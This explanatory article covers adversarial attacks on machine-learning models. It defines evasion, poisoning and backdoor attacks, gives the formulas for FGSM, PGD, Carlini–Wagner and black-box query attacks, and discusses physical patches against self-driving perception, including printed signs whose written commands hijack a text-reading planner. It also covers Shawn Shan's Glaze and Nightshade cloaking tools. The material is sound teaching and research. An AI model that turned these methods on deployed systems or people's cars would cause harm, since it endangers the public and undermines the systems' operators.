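# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models, with Shawn Shan's work on evasion and poisoning

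## How machine-learning models are attacked: the basic terms

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its training examples and the inputs it later receives, so anyone who can influence either has some influence over what the system does. A spammer who pads a message with harmless words to get it past a filter is attacking a model in this sense. So is an illustrator who alters a picture before posting it so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The computer scientist Shawn Shan has built tools for people in the illustrator's position: Fawkes for photographs of faces, and Glaze and Nightshade for art.

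### Models, loss, gradients and features

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in a picture, and returns an output f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. For example, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale picture of 784 pixels. These feed a layer of 100 units, which feeds a second layer of 100. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squashes the sum into a fixed range. A last layer produces ten probabilities, one per digit. The weights and constants in all three layers make up θ, which has 89,610 entries. The trained network misread 1.64% of the digits in a test set not used in training.

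Training is the search for a good θ. It requires labelled examples (here, pictures paired with the digit y that each one shows) and a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a 3, the loss is about 0.1 when the network gives "3" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives "3" a probability of 0.01.

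To bring the loss down, the training program computes its gradient, a list that states for every parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The program then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ loss(f(x; θ), y)

Here η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the most common way to train a neural network, repeats this update on one small batch of examples after another.

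Once training ends, θ stays fixed and the model only computes outputs. But anyone with a copy of the model can still compute gradients, with respect to the input as well as the parameters. For a picture, the input gradients show how the loss would change if each *pixel's* value changed slightly, and attackers use them to decide how to alter the picture.

The layers before the last one form the feature extractor. They turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, which the model uses to compare images. In the digit network, the features are the 100 numbers that leave the second layer. Pictures of the same digit tend to be near one another in that 100-dimensional space, so the last layer only has to draw boundaries between groups. A single feature need not correspond to anything a person could name. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that scored highest on one unit, then those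 that scored highest on a random mixture of units, and found the second collection just as coherent as the first. The information seems to lie in an image's position in the whole space rather than in individual features.

Developers often take a feature extractor from one model and build another system on top of it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a vision system for the iCub humanoid robot in which a deep network extracts features and a separate, simpler classifier uses them to tell 28 objects apart. When the researchers perturbed pictures strongly enough, the features became indistinguishable from those of a different object, although the pictures were still far from resembling it. Shan's tools exploit this difference between a model's features and what a person sees.

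### How a text-to-image model works

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of these models. The design has four parts. An image encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. A decoder turns a latent back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoiser is a network that removes noise from latents, guided by the text.

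Researchers designed diffusion models to work on latents to reduce computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, much of it spent on detail too fine for a viewer to notice.

Training goes as follows. The program takes a captioned picture, encodes it as a latent z₀, and mixes in random noise ε:

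zₜ = aₜ z₀ + bₜ ε

As the step number t rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows, until only noise remains. The denoiser receives the noisy latent zₜ, the number t and the encoded caption, and it outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the program actually added. The denoiser uses the caption through cross-attention. At several layers, it scores each position in the grid against each piece of the caption and passes information from the caption to the grid in proportion to the scores. A very noisy picture reveals little about its content, so a denoiser that has linked the word "dog" to the features of dogs will make better estimates when the caption mentions one. Training on many examples therefore teaches the model to associate words with visual content.

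To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing part of the estimated noise each time. It then passes the final latent to the decoder. The image encoder is used only when the model takes in pictures.

Developers have since replaced most of the components but kept the arrangement. Stable Diffusion used a pre-trained text encoder, and *More Than Generation* (2025) lists CLIP and T5 as typical choices. *Lens* (2026), an image generator released in May, instead uses a language model with 20 billion parameters. Feng et al. (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, trace the move from convolutional denoisers, called U-Nets, to transformers, the architecture that language models use. The training target has also changed. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), current models use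 either diffusion or flow matching. Flow matching mixes picture and noise along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − σₜ) z₀ + σₜ ε, and trains the network to predict the line's direction, ε − z₀.

The image encoder is useful to someone who wants to interfere with training, because all these latent models pass a training picture through one before the denoiser learns anything from it. Developers also reuse encoders. *Lens*, for example, takes its encoder from an earlier model, FLUX.2. Someone with a copy of a public encoder can therefore work out how changing a picture's pixels will change its features, without having the rest of the generator.

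Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small new set of pictures, using the same loss and starting from the existing θ. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes DreamBooth, a popular method in which the user supplies three to five pictures of a subject and captions them with a made-up identifier and an ordinary noun, as in "A [V] dog". Including the identifier in a prompt then makes the model generate pictures of that particular dog. LoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024) explains that it uses the product of two thin matrices, called low-rank factors, in place of a large matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, two factors of rank 4 hold 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

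Style mimicry is easy because fine-tuning a model requires as few as 20 works by the artist and usually takes less than 20 minutes on a low-end graphics processor (Shan, 2025, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*). Companies also train models incrementally, to save computation. The first widely used version of Stable Diffusion took more than 150,000 hours of processor time, so its makers built later versions by training earlier ones further. Training images come from the open web. Shan cites the LAION dataset, whose compilers gathered more than 5 billion image addresses with captions from 3 billion web pages and filtered them only lightly. A picture posted today may therefore be used to train a model years after that model first appeared.

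### Threat models

Calling a model secure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli's scheme for threat models is still broadly the one in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses much the same scheme.

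An attacker may aim to violate a system's integrity, availability or privacy. A spammer attacks a filter's integrity by getting one message past it while it still works for everybody else, and attacks its availability by making it block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. Goals also vary in how specific they are, since some attackers need the model to give a picture one chosen label, while others accept any wrong label.

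Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker has full access to its internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs or has no access at all. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know a network's architecture but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because it is the worst case, and a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers. Biggio and Roli add that black-box attackers usually know something about the model. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals, which is often enough to build a substitute model and practise on it.

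The attacker's capability is the data the attacker can change and the limits on those changes. For example, malicious software has to keep working after its author disguises it. An altered photograph usually has to look unaltered, so researchers set a maximum size for the change, which they write as δ. They call this maximum the perturbation budget.

The attacker's capabilities also determine when an attack takes place, and the NIST taxonomy separates its main classes by this timing. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker changes only its inputs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the damage appears later, in ordinary use. Poisoning is clean-label when the attacker leaves the labels correct, or has no control over them, so that a person checking the data would find nothing wrong. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first poisons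 the training data so that the model learns a response to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and later presents an input that contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also list privacy attacks, in which someone queries a deployed model to reconstruct its training data or extract the model itself.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The first real-world cases involved spam. In January 2004, at the MIT Spam Conference, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on a filter that judged messages by their words. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. For the second, Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages to one user, each with random added words and a hidden remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived. He then trained another filter on the results, which identified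 a small set of words that would get a spam message past the original filter. In the terms above, this was a black-box evasion attack with a substitute model. It was impractical because a mail program that does not load remote images cuts off the feedback.

In the same period, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and then Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied filters that add up a weight for each word. They showed that a few changes, starting with the words of greatest weight, could defeat such a filter and leave the message readable. Poisoning attacks followed soon after. In 2006, Roberto Perdisci and colleagues fed fake network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms, corrupting the signatures it produced. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues filled spam with many words from ordinary mail, and a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate mail.

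For some years researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist evasion. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear classifier, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity gave protection. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy was too crude for a nonlinear model. Biggio's group instead followed the classifier's gradient and easily evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the new attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. This is an early example of a recurring problem in the field, where a system looks robust because nobody has yet attacked it properly.

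Szegedy and colleagues developed nearly the same method in the same year while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would switch a network's answer. Biggio and Roli report that the team expected to see visible changes to the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. For the digit network described earlier, an average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training pictures to zero. Random noise about five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of them. So the network generally tolerated disturbance, except in particular directions. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, at rates between 2% and 29% depending on the network.

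The paper named these inputs adversarial examples, and the name drew far more researchers into the field. Biggio and Roli object to histories of the field that begin with it. Biggio has a stake in the matter because he did some of the earlier work, but the record of spam and malware attacks supports their objection. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers are still studying the phenomenon that Szegedy and colleagues found, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states its conclusion.

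### Shawn Shan, and the data owner as attacker

Shan began working on the subject as an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, in Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's computer science group. Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, dates Fawkes to Shan's final undergraduate year. Shan stayed for his doctorate. According to MIT Technology Review's *Shawn Shan* (2024), image generators took off in 2022, artists began finding imitations of their work among the results, and Shan and his two advisers then decided to build a tool to help. Glaze came out in early 2023 and Nightshade that October. The magazine named Shan its Innovator of the Year in 2024. He completed his dissertation in August 2025, and Dartmouth's page *Shawn Shan* now lists him as an assistant professor of computer science.

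Shan developed the tools with a group and wrote the algorithm behind Glaze. The University of Chicago's *Three UChicago PhD Students from the Department of Computer Science* also names Emily Wenger, Jenna Cryan and Rana Hanocka as Glaze's developers, with Zhao and Zheng leading the project.

In most of the literature, the attacker is a criminal or a saboteur, and the victim is whoever runs the model. In Shan's dissertation, the attacker is the owner of the data, someone whose photographs or drawings a company has collected without asking, and the target is the company or individual mimic who trains a model on them. The owner carries out a poisoning attack by adding a perturbation, called a cloak, to a picture before publishing it, so that a model trained on the picture learns something false.

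Shan argues for cloaking on the grounds that it needs no cooperation from the developer, while the alternatives all depend on somebody else. Many web crawlers ignore the files in which site owners ask them to stay away. Training methods that limit what a model retains about any one person work only if the developer chooses to use them, and they would not stop a model from learning a style. Lawsuits and legislation can take years and mostly apply only within one country.

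The owner is in a weak position by the standards of the threat models above. They control only their own pictures, and only until they are published. The perturbation budget is small because the audience must still find the pictures worth looking at. The owner seldom knows which model will train on the pictures, so a cloak computed with one feature extractor has to work on others. A security engineer would call filtering or cleaning the training data a defence against poisoning, but from the artist's point of view it is the attack.

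## Changing an input to cause an error: evasion attacks

In an evasion attack the model's parameters stay fixed, so the attacker's whole task is to find a perturbation δ to add to an input x. If any wrong answer will do, the task can take the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

maximise loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

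Here y is the correct label, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget. The attacker changes x to raise the loss, whereas training changes θ to lower it. The attack succeeds if the model's most probable label is no longer y.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, t, lowers the loss for t instead. Szegedy and colleagues had posed this problem without a fixed budget. They looked for the smallest δ that makes the model output t while keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so that the result is still a picture.

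Fixing the budget lets researchers estimate what share of a test set an attacker could make the model misclassify. They subtract that share from 100% and report the result as robust accuracy. Finding the worst δ exactly is computationally intractable in general, so every attack algorithm is an approximation, and one that misses adversarial examples makes the model look more robust than it is.

### How large a change is

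The size of δ depends on the choice of distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, max |δᵢ|. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²). Some attacks use L0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changed.

In a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both L-infinity and L2. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.02 and an L2 distance of 2. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore permits the overall shift and forbids the single-pixel change, while an L2 budget of 1.5 does the reverse.

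The change to an input must leave the correct answer the same, and a small budget ensures this without anyone having to relabel thousands of altered pictures. Papers often say that the change must be imperceptible, but some standard budgets are easy to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allowed changes of 0.25 per pixel to handwritten digits, reasoning that almost every pixel is either ink or blank and people can still read the result. This reasoning fails above 0.5, because the attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attack.

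Distances are also a poor guide to what people see. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large δ by any of these measures, and two altered pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can look very different. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attacker would be required to make an undetectable change, and found none. For example, someone who streams a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers also want the stream to get through. Shan's cloaks, which came later, are closer to a real case of this requirement, although even an artist may accept some visible change.

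Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness to small perturbations is a poor measure of its security. That seems right for a model that withstands small perturbations. But a model that fails against them is also vulnerable to an attacker who is allowed to make larger changes, since that attacker can still make small ones.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear model shows how a faint change can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. Every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

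The attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight and lowers each pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, and the 10,000 pixels together add 2. If the attacker raised or lowered pixels at random, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical total would be 0.0002 × √10,000, or 0.02, which is a hundred times smaller.

Suppose also that the model converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, and that the original picture scores −1, so the probability of "yes" is 27%. The aligned change raises the score to +1 and the probability to 73%, while random noise of the same strength typically moves the probability by less than half a percentage point. The gap is wider for larger pictures, because the effect of an aligned change on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of random noise grows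 only in proportion to the square root of that number.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbing the images with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation is the pattern of signs of the classifier's weights, and it does not look related to 3s or 7s.

### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

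A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient for each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that such networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x; θ), y))

The attack program runs the picture through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and works backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on each pixel. It keeps only the signs of these gradients and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Ignoring the sizes makes sense under an L-infinity budget, which limits each pixel's change separately, so moving an unimportant pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. To get a chosen label t, the program moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for t.

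One such step made a maxout network, a strong design at the time, misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at a budget of 0.25. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% of images at a budget of 0.1.

The weakness of the method is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x. As the picture moves away from x, the direction that raises the loss may change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

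xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(xₖ; θ), y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.03, a pixel that began at 0.40 may end anywhere from 0.37 to 0.43. If a step takes it to 0.44, the projection sets it back to 0.43. The program usually starts from a random point within the budget and may run the search several times and keep the best result. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.

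They also tested how much the starting point matters by running the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but with nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out a rare perturbation that is far worse for the model.

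Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to resist attack, but its measured robustness fell as the attacks used more computation. Its accuracy was 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

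### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. In its L2 version, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before the last step turns the scores into probabilities. If the target label scores 4 and the highest score among the other labels is 9, then g is 5. It falls to zero when the target catches up. With κ = 0, raising the target's score further doesn't reduce g, so the rest of the search goes into shrinking δ. With a larger κ, the attack searches for an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

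The search runs as follows.

1. The program writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w. It can then search over w freely and always have a valid picture.
2. It picks a value for c, the constant that balances the two terms, and runs 10,000 steps of gradient descent. If c is too small, the picture hardly changes and the attack fails. If c is too large, the picture changes more than it needs to.
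3. It repeats the descent for 20 values of c, closing in on the smallest one that works.
4. It rounds every pixel to one of the brightness levels that an image file can store. If rounding undoes the attack, it adjusts single pixels until the attack works again. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, which matters little for a change of 0.1 but a great deal for a change of 0.004.

Using raw scores avoided a problem with cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks mostly used. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search stops even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Defensive distillation owed much of its apparent success to this effect. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against it every time.

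They also compared attacks on undefended networks. The table shows the success rate when the target was a randomly chosen wrong label. The figures in brackets are the average L-infinity change among successful attacks. The iterated method in the second row is essentially PGD without the random start. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
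|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity version | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

A single step often causes *some* error, but it works poorly for reaching one chosen label out of 1,000. Under L-infinity, most of the improvement comes from repeating the step. Carlini and Wagner's attack made a larger improvement under L2. For the easiest target label on CIFAR-10, it needed an average change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, the best earlier method. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than previous L2 attacks, but no attack in the comparison took more than a few minutes per picture.

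### Attacks without access to the model

All these algorithms need the model's gradients, which an outsider does not have. But attacks computed on one model tend to work on others, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so they cannot just be accidents of one training run. An attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting examples on the real target. This works even for targets such as decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

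Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that the attacker does not need a labelled dataset. Their attacker sees only the label that the target gives to each input. The attacker collects a few pictures of the right general kind, perhaps ten of each digit, and uses the target to label them. After training a substitute on these labels, the attacker makes a new picture from each old one by moving its pixels in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest. The target labels the new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds. When the team sent random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

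Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models that three commercial services had trained for them. The misclassification rates were 84.24% for MetaMind's model, 96.19% for Amazon's and 88.94% for Google's. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) adds that the Google result took 800 queries, and that a better way of choosing queries raised the rate to 97.72% with 2,000 queries. The tests were easy for the attacker because they used handwritten digits and, in Google's case, a budget of 0.3, which leaves plainly visible marks. An attacker can raise the success rate by increasing κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack, because examples that fool the substitute by a wide margin are more likely to fool another model.

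The other black-box approach does without a substitute and queries the target repeatedly about the picture under attack. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging a pixel up, then down, and comparing the two losses:

∂loss/∂xᵢ ≈ [loss(x + h·eᵢ) − loss(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number and eᵢ is a change to pixel i alone. Estimating one gradient for a picture of 10,000 pixels takes 20,000 queries, so 40 steps of PGD would take 800,000. Changing many pixels slightly at once, in random patterns, gives a rougher estimate with far fewer queries. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original until the label is about to change. The attacker then tries small sideways moves and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original while the label stays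 wrong.

Query attacks adapt to the target model itself, so they do not need to transfer from another model. But the operator can charge for queries, limit them, or notice thousands of near-identical pictures from one account. Query attacks are also useless to the artists Shan aims to protect, because they cannot query a model that may not exist yet.

### Printed patches, glasses and road signs

A perturbation in a file reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it, but printing shifts the colours, and the print's appearance to the camera varies with distance, angle and light. The attacker also cannot control most of what the camera records, so physical attacks usually confine the change to a small area, such as a sticker, and allow any change within it. To keep the pattern effective as conditions vary, the attack program pastes it into many pictures at different sizes, angles and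 brightness levels, and adjusts it using the gradient of the average loss.

In an early physical attack, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used a pair of patterned glasses to make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a real intruder would use them, because at a guarded checkpoint the disguise would also have to fool the guard.

Attacks on object detectors can be very effective. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), the researchers fixed an A4 printout of an adversarial patch to a pedestrian's chest and filmed the pedestrian from a car. The detector completely failed to find the person. When blank paper replaced the patch, it detected the person with confidence above 0.9, so the pattern caused the failure. The experiment covered only close range, where a missed pedestrian matters most. It also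 tested only the detector, and a car has other ways of noticing an obstacle.

The best evidence on production cars comes from a study of road signs, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from a detector: RP2, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two public models and tested the stickers on four recent cars from best-selling US brands. On sunny afternoons, they drove the cars at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The cars supported five combinations of car and sign, so with two models there were ten tests per attack, each run three times.

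| Attack | Success on the model it was computed on (original paper) | Success on other research models (original paper) | Tests that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks targeted stop-sign recognition on the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

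Wang and colleagues suspect that one cause is memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To defeat such a car, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it works at all ten only 35% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance overall. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model.

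But memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that did not remember signs withstood all six attacks, and the one car that the stickers fooled did remember them. The attacks probably failed in large part because they transfer poorly to unfamiliar models.

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign has easier options than an adversarial sticker. Gilmer and colleagues observe that putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no expertise and works on every model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, makes the related point that a car that misses a stop sign should still detect cross traffic and brake. A sticker does have an advantage over a bag, because human drivers may see nothing wrong and leave it there.

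More recent tests of whole driving systems give mixed results. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites two experiments. In one, attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time had no effect once tracking, planning and control were included. In the other, patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

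*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reports patches meant to change how a self-driving car reads a traffic light. In bright sun, at junctions with a single light, the patches slightly reduced the system's confidence but never changed its output. Under cloud, they changed the output inconsistently, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. This behavior is dangerous, even though it was not the attacker's goal.

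Some newer designs replace the separate stages with one network that goes from camera images to a planned path, which may remove the protection the stages gave. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on two such planners, using recorded drives. For DiffusionDrive, the patches raised the share of cases with an unsafely short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The other planner, GTRS-Dense, barely reacted to the patches but did badly when the attacker could alter the whole image. Planners that also read text can be misled by signs with written commands. Such signs misled one called DriveLM in 81.8% of tests, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

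The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black-and-white stripes that make a camera system misjudge how far away an obstacle is. The stripes affect both conventional and learned depth algorithms. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that cameras made by the surveillance company Flock failed to recognise a wrapped Toyota as a car, but a single car is not enough to establish a success rate.

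Even a success rate means little without the test conditions, as the traffic-light patches show. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes judging a patch by the full set of viewing conditions in which it works. The evidence so far shows that printed patterns can reliably defeat a particular detector at a particular distance, and occasionally a production car, but nobody has shown one that works across many makes of car in ordinary driving.

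### Hard cases for the definition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model gets it wrong although a person would not. If a model labels an untouched photograph of a cat as a dog, that is an ordinary mistake. The formulas do not distinguish the two, because δ = 0 (no change) is within every budget. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20% of cases. Their ImageNet tests therefore used only pictures that the network had labelled correctly. But robust accuracy normally counts ordinary mistakes as failures, so it cannot exceed accuracy on clean pictures.

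Gilmer and colleagues prefer a broader definition, taken from Ian Goodfellow, that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. This includes image spam that a spammer composes from scratch. Such spam has no original x, so there is no δ for a budget to limit.

A large, garish patch on a stop sign exceeds any small L-infinity budget, but the patched sign is still an adversarial example because any driver can read it. A sign covered by a bag is not an adversarial example, because the driver can't see the sign either and a model that reports no stop sign has described the scene correctly. The car may still crash, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' view that security involves much more than adversarial examples. Their case of a pedestrian in a T-shirt printed with a road sign is harder to classify, because the model correctly detects a sign in the picture and errs only in treating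 it as one that applies to traffic.

Some pictures are ambiguous to people. If half of all readers see a scrawled digit as a 4 and half as a 9, a perturbation that changes the model's answer from one to the other has not caused an error, even if the dataset lists only one label as correct. Carlini and Wagner produced an extreme case by starting from a black picture, which their digit network classified as a 1. Small changes to the picture changed the network's output to each of the other digits in turn, although a person could not recognise a digit in any of the resulting pictures. The network could not give the correct answer, "no digit", because its probabilities for the ten digits must add up to 1.

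Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that small perturbations can also mislead people who have only a moment to look, so the definition has to assume a person with enough time.

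## Why small changes can mislead a model

The algorithms above find adversarial examples but don't show why they exist. A good explanation must account for why a network that tolerates random noise fails under a much fainter change in the right direction, and why that change often misleads a separately trained network too. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be real, since an attack needs only one weakness.

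### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, which lets many small aligned changes add up to a large one. Deep networks are nearly linear partly by design, because linear units are easy to train. The most popular units are linear over most of their range, and people tune S-shaped units to stay mostly in their nearly straight middle part.

Apart from the success of the one-step attack, their best evidence is a control experiment on handwritten digits. A network trained on fast gradient sign examples misclassified 17.9% of attacked pictures. Two networks trained on random changes of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as a network with no special training. Random changes mostly cancel out in a near-linear model, so training on them barely prepares it for changes that all push the output in the same direction.

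Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity explains how faint changes add up, but it does not explain why training puts so much weight on patterns people do not notice.

### The geometry of many dimensions

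Justin Gilmer and others attribute adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry. They show that for certain data distributions, any classifier's decision boundary passes close to a large share of the inputs.

Suppose a classifier labels points on a sphere of radius 1 and is wrong on 1% of the surface, with the errors forming a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is about 1.27 from the cap. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of it begins only 0.074 above the equator. Half of all points are then within about 0.074 of an error, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart. No other arrangement of the errors would put them farther from the other points.

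The argument depends on how the data are spread, and photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Ilyas and colleagues add that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets, so geometry alone cannot explain why ordinary classifiers are so fragile.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set for each class by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The samples from a standard network varied along about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied along about 10.

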